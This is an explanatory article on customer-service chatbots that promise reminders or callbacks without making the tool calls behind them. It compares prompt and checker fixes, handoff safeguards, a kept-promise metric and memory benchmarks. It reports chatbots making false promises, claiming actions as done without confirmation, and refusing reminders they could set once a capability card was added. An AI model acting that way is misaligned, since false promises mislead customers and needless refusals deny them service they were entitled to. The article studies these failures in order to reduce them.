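A "capability card" adds instructions that the model must not promise a later action unless it has made the necessary tool call in the same reply, and must not report anything as done without a tool's confirmation. The card also lists the tools to use and includes an instruction to say plainly when none of them can do what the user wants.

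The most elaborate fix checks every finished reply with the same process Tang and colleagues used to measure failures. If the checker finds any failure, the model that wrote the reply rewrites it. This happened to 1,711 replies (29.2% of the total).

The table shows changes in percentage points for the general assistant. Before any fix, 45.9% of replies failed when the assistant had no tools, and 14.8% failed when it had a scheduler. The assistant cannot over-refuse without tools, because it could not have fulfilled any of the requests.

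| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Over-refusal, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of limits | −20.9 | −0.1 (no clear change) | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The last two columns have different denominators. The failure rate covers all 1,172 replies in that deployment, while over-refusal covers only the 772 replies to requests that the scheduler could serve. The card removed about 52 failures and added about 68 wrong refusals, while rewriting removed about 147 failures and added about six wrong refusals. The card might still be worth using, because a customer who is wrongly refused a reminder can set one elsewhere, but one who is falsely promised a reminder has no reason to.

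Rewriting caused more over-refusal where the chatbot had a memory tool, raising it by 5.0 points. Promises to remember were also the hardest to remove. Without tools, and with both personas combined, the statement reduced the failure rate for memory requests from 82% to 56%, the card reduced it to 28% and rewriting reduced it to 14%. For callback requests, which matter more in customer service, the failure rate fell from 24% to 16% with the statement, 1% with the card and almost zero with rewriting.

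The statement is more useful to a support chatbot than you would expect from the scheduler results. When the support agent had a ticket tool, the statement lowered its failure rate from 16.7% to 11.7%, and over-refusal stayed at 0.5%. It also lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate without tools from 4.4% to 1.7%. The statement is only a few sentences long, so most operators have little reason to leave it out.

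Rewriting probably works somewhat less well than the results suggest, because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and then scored the new versions. A bad rewrite would count as fixed if the checker missed the problem. The checker also wrongly flags some honest replies, which then get rewritten.

The checker is also expensive, because it uses GPT-6.1 Sol to read each reply at least twice. After rewriting, the small models failed in about 3.4% of replies without tools and 2.3% with a scheduler. GPT-6.1 Sol with no fix failed in 4.4% without tools and about 3% with a scheduler. An operator who can afford to run this checker on every message should therefore consider having GPT-6.1 Sol write the replies instead. A cheaper checker might change that recommendation, but Tang and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol throughout.

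### Why the tool still goes unused

If a chatbot writes "I'll remind you at nine" without calling its scheduler, none of the three fixes reliably gets the customer a reminder.

The statement describes what the scheduler does without telling the model to use it. When Tang and colleagues added the statement, the share of promises made without the necessary tool call did not fall, and may have risen.

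The card tells the model to call the scheduler, but this share barely moved. The card's prohibitions had more effect than that instruction, and the models declined to set reminders they could have set.

Rewriting happens after the model has finished calling tools, so it can replace "I'll remind you at nine" with an honest sentence but can't set the reminder. The share of unanchored promises fell by 5.6 points because the rewritten replies withdrew promises, not because the models set more reminders.

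Tang and colleagues conclude that the model would have to change. Operators may have simpler options that the experiment did not cover. The checker could send a flagged reply back to the model while it can still use its tools, with an instruction to make the missing call. Or the chat window could offer a "Remind me" button or a choice of callback times. Ordinary software would then make the booking, and the model would only have to report the result.

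### Repairing the handoff

A reply checker cannot detect an abandoned handoff, so the operator needs other precautions to prevent one. Those below address the ways handoffs break, but none comes from a controlled comparison like the one above.

The software should **confirm the ticket** before the chatbot promises follow-up. After receiving a case number, it should retrieve the ticket and check that it is in the right queue, with the customer's contact details and the promised date, because a case number may mean only that the ticketing system accepted some data. If the system doesn't respond in time, the ticket may or may not exist, so the chatbot should say that it couldn't confirm the request and give the customer another way to get help.

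**Every template should have an owner.** The operator should keep a list of all its fallback templates, with the team or system that carries out each promise, the hours when it can do so, the template's owner and the date of the last test. An employee who plans to close a mailbox can then search the list to see whether a chatbot depends on it. If a template's owner leaves, the chatbot should send a version without the promise until someone else takes over. If a chatbot generates its replies, the operator can list the kinds of promise the chatbot is allowed to make.

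**Testing the whole route** means having an employee pose as a customer, trigger the message, leave a working phone number and wait for the call. Automated tests can reliably show that tickets arrive, but only a test that waits for the result shows whether anyone acts on them. Some tests should take place at weekends and after software changes, and staff should not be able to recognise them, because they may answer test tickets first. A few tests are not enough, because if one ticket in ten goes unanswered at random, ten tests have about a 35% chance of missing the problem. Running thirty reduces that chance to about 4%.

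**Tell the customer about a missed deadline.** A timer that runs separately from the staff queue can check each case when its deadline arrives. If nobody has answered, the customer might receive this message:

> We said we'd call you by 5 p.m. today, and we haven't. Your case is still open. If you'd rather not wait, you can call the number on your bill and quote case 4417.

The message should include a new date only if staff have agreed to one. A company with a large backlog may dislike sending the message, because it has to admit the failure and will get more calls from customers. But without the message, those customers would still be waiting, and some might miss a payment or dispute deadline.

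### The kept-promise rate

Operators need a measure that starts with what the chatbot promised. A kept-promise rate can be defined as:

kept-promise rate = promises fulfilled by their deadline ÷ all promises whose deadline has passed

In an invented example, a water company's chatbot promises 1,000 callbacks in March, and all the deadlines have now passed.

| What happened | Promises |
|---|---|
| The chatbot created no ticket | 300 |
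| Staff called on time | 560 |
| Staff called late | 90 |
| Staff had a ticket but never called | 50 |

The kept-promise rate is 56%, but a manager who looked only at the ticketing system would see 700 tickets and 650 completed calls, and could report that staff had answered 93% of requests. Even the share of tickets answered on time would be 80%. Both figures leave out the 300 customers without a ticket.

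Data on the promises therefore has to come from the chat records. Stored templates are easy to count, but generated promises require a detector and some human checking, since most of the empty promises the detector flagged in ordinary ChatGPT conversations were false alarms.

The breakdown also shows that the missing tickets are the place to start. Fixing them would raise the rate to 80% if staff could answer the extra 300 tickets as promptly as the others. But they would have 43% more tickets to handle, so without more staff the calls might come later.

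An operator could raise the rate without helping anyone by promising calls within three weeks or by refusing to arrange them at all. It should therefore also report the typical promised wait and how many customers asked for a call but were not offered one. It should decide in advance how to count customers who cancel or don't pick up, and it should not count closing a ticket as making a call. Publishing the rate with these details would let customers compare how reliably companies keep their promises, which they cannot tell from the wording of a chat.

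### What a person can achieve after taking over

Even when the promise is kept and a person follows up, that person may not be able to solve the customer's problem. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when human workers took over from a chatbot at Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba.

In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. One group handled every chat without AI. In the other, an AI system handled routine chats while the workers supervised it and dealt with more complicated ones. Monitoring software prompted a worker to take over when a request was beyond the AI's abilities or a customer seemed upset. Workers could also choose to step in earlier.

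The AI started 11,069 chats, and people took over in 65% of them. Wang and colleagues compared each of these chats with a similar one that a person had handled from start to finish. Customers rated the service from one to five, and a return about the same issue within seven days counted as a repeat contact.

| How the AI's chat continued | Share of chats | Repeat contacts | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
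| Software detected a technical limit and a worker took over | 44.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| A worker stepped in before the software asked | 12.3% | 3.2 points lower, on weak evidence | 0.524 lower |
| Software detected an upset customer and a worker took over | 8.6% | 6.0 points higher | 0.928 lower |
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | No clear difference | 0.858 lower |

Chats that a person took over because the chatbot had reached its technical limits lasted about a fifth longer than fully human ones, but the customers were as satisfied and no more likely to get in touch again. Customers can therefore still get good service after a chatbot reaches its limits if a person is ready to take over.

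Human help achieved less once a customer was upset. Repeat contacts rose among the upset customers whom workers helped, which suggests that workers left more of their problems unsolved. The low ratings are weaker evidence, because they were almost as low when the AI finished alone, and those customers did not come back more often. Some people may simply have disliked dealing with the AI.

Wang and colleagues give two related reasons. The software usually detected upset customers late in the chat, after their frustration had built up. Workers then put in less effort, sending an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical handoff. They showed as much empathy but did less to find information or offer solutions, perhaps because they thought the chat could not be saved.

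Part of the difference probably comes from the customers. Alibaba randomised the workers but could not randomise which customers became upset. Wang and colleagues matched the chats on twelve characteristics. Even so, a customer who gets upset may have a harder problem than a similar customer who doesn't, and might have been unhappy even if a human had handled the chat from the start. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the harm done by a late handoff.

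Alibaba's arrangement was also close to ideal, because every AI chat already had a named supervisor. A customer who waits two days for a callback has more time to become frustrated, and one who waits for a call that never comes may be angry by the time they reach anyone. Operators should probably transfer a chat as soon as it needs a tool or authority the chatbot lacks, without waiting for signs of distress.

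Early transfers need staff, but automation can free some of their time. When Alibaba's workers supervised the AI, their other chats became 1.8% shorter and received ratings 0.091 points higher than those of the comparison group. The workers also switched away from these chats less often.

### Assistants that can act later

Some newer assistants continue working after a conversation ends, so they can keep many more promises. OpenAI introduced personal agents called Dots in September 2026. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and can work around the clock, according to the Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). In December, OpenAI extended Dots to the Plus subscription, and *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as watching several websites for a suitable apartment. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) describes similar products, including Muse and Grok Bot, which continue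 work and return to the user for approval.

A chatbot that runs only when the user writes cannot keep a promise such as "I'll let you know when a flat comes up", but a Dot could. Even a Dot cannot control whether a company's staff make a promised call.

An assistant that can act later must also do so at the right moment. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested it in eight language models by adapting a board game that researchers use with people. Over a simulated week, each model had to carry out daily activities while remembering 81 tasks, such as taking medication at nine or booking an appointment when a slot opened. Some cues were visible only if the model chose to check a clock, an inbox or another source.

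The main score, F1, falls when a model misses a task or acts at the wrong time. GPT-5.4 did best, with 79.1%, in a version where models could switch on regular prompts to check for changes. All eight models averaged 65.1% in that version.

Some of the hardest tasks resemble the promises in fallback messages. Even in the most successful version for each kind of task, models completed an average of 50.0% of tasks carried over from an earlier day and 47.2% of those whose time or details had changed. They completed at most 16.7% of tasks that required checking a source other than the clock, as a chatbot would have to do to keep the promise "I'll tell you when your refund arrives."

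Automatically prompting the models every 30 simulated minutes did not solve the problem. It raised the number of wrong actions from 199 to 489 across the eight models, and the average F1 score fell slightly. GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, so these scores may underestimate current assistants.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders within a single conversation. For example, a user mentions that a cello is in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things and later writes "I've arrived." The model should mention the cello without being asked. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.2 gave 94.9% of the reminders that were due. But when the user had already dealt with the problem, it correctly stayed quiet only 43.9% of the time. An assistant that reminds people this freely will keep more of its promises, but its users may learn to ignore the reminders.

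Models give reminders more reliably when users explicitly ask for them. On tasks like the cello example, GPT-4.1 gave 57.4% of reminders when the user had only mentioned the fact, and all of them when the user had asked for a reminder. Promises usually follow a request, so they should be easier to keep. However, in much longer conversations, GPT-4.1 gave only 80.6% of the requested reminders, and 40.7% if the user's latest message also asked for something else.

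Storing the information also doesn't ensure that a chatbot will act on it. In conversations of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments models process), GPT-4o answered at least 98% of direct questions about facts from earlier in the conversation, but acted on those facts without being asked less than 40% of the time.

A separate list of unfinished tasks may help. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that records each goal, the condition for acting on it and the messages that support it. When something new happens, the model decides whether to act, wait or look for more information. On PM-Bench, the system raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score from 52% to 76% and cut missed tasks from 57% to 25%, with fewer false alarms.

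Sonnet also received feedback from the benchmark's scorer after each simulated day, which a real assistant would not get. GPT-4o improved from 48% to 70% on this test without such feedback, so the system does seem to help. Making Sonnet discard its unfinished tasks at each new event lowered its score by only about two points, so much of the improvement must have come from other parts of the system.

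An ordinary scheduler is safer than the model's memory for a promise with a fixed time, because the scheduler starts the task when it is due. The model's judgement matters more when a promise depends on an event or the user changes the plan.

The system built by Bei and colleagues normally removes a one-off task from its list once the assistant has acted, but they warn that removing the task does not confirm that the user's goal has been met. If an assistant emails the billing team and then removes the task, it will not notice that nobody replied. To keep a promise of an answer by Thursday, it needs another task for Thursday to check whether the answer has come and tell the user if it hasn't.
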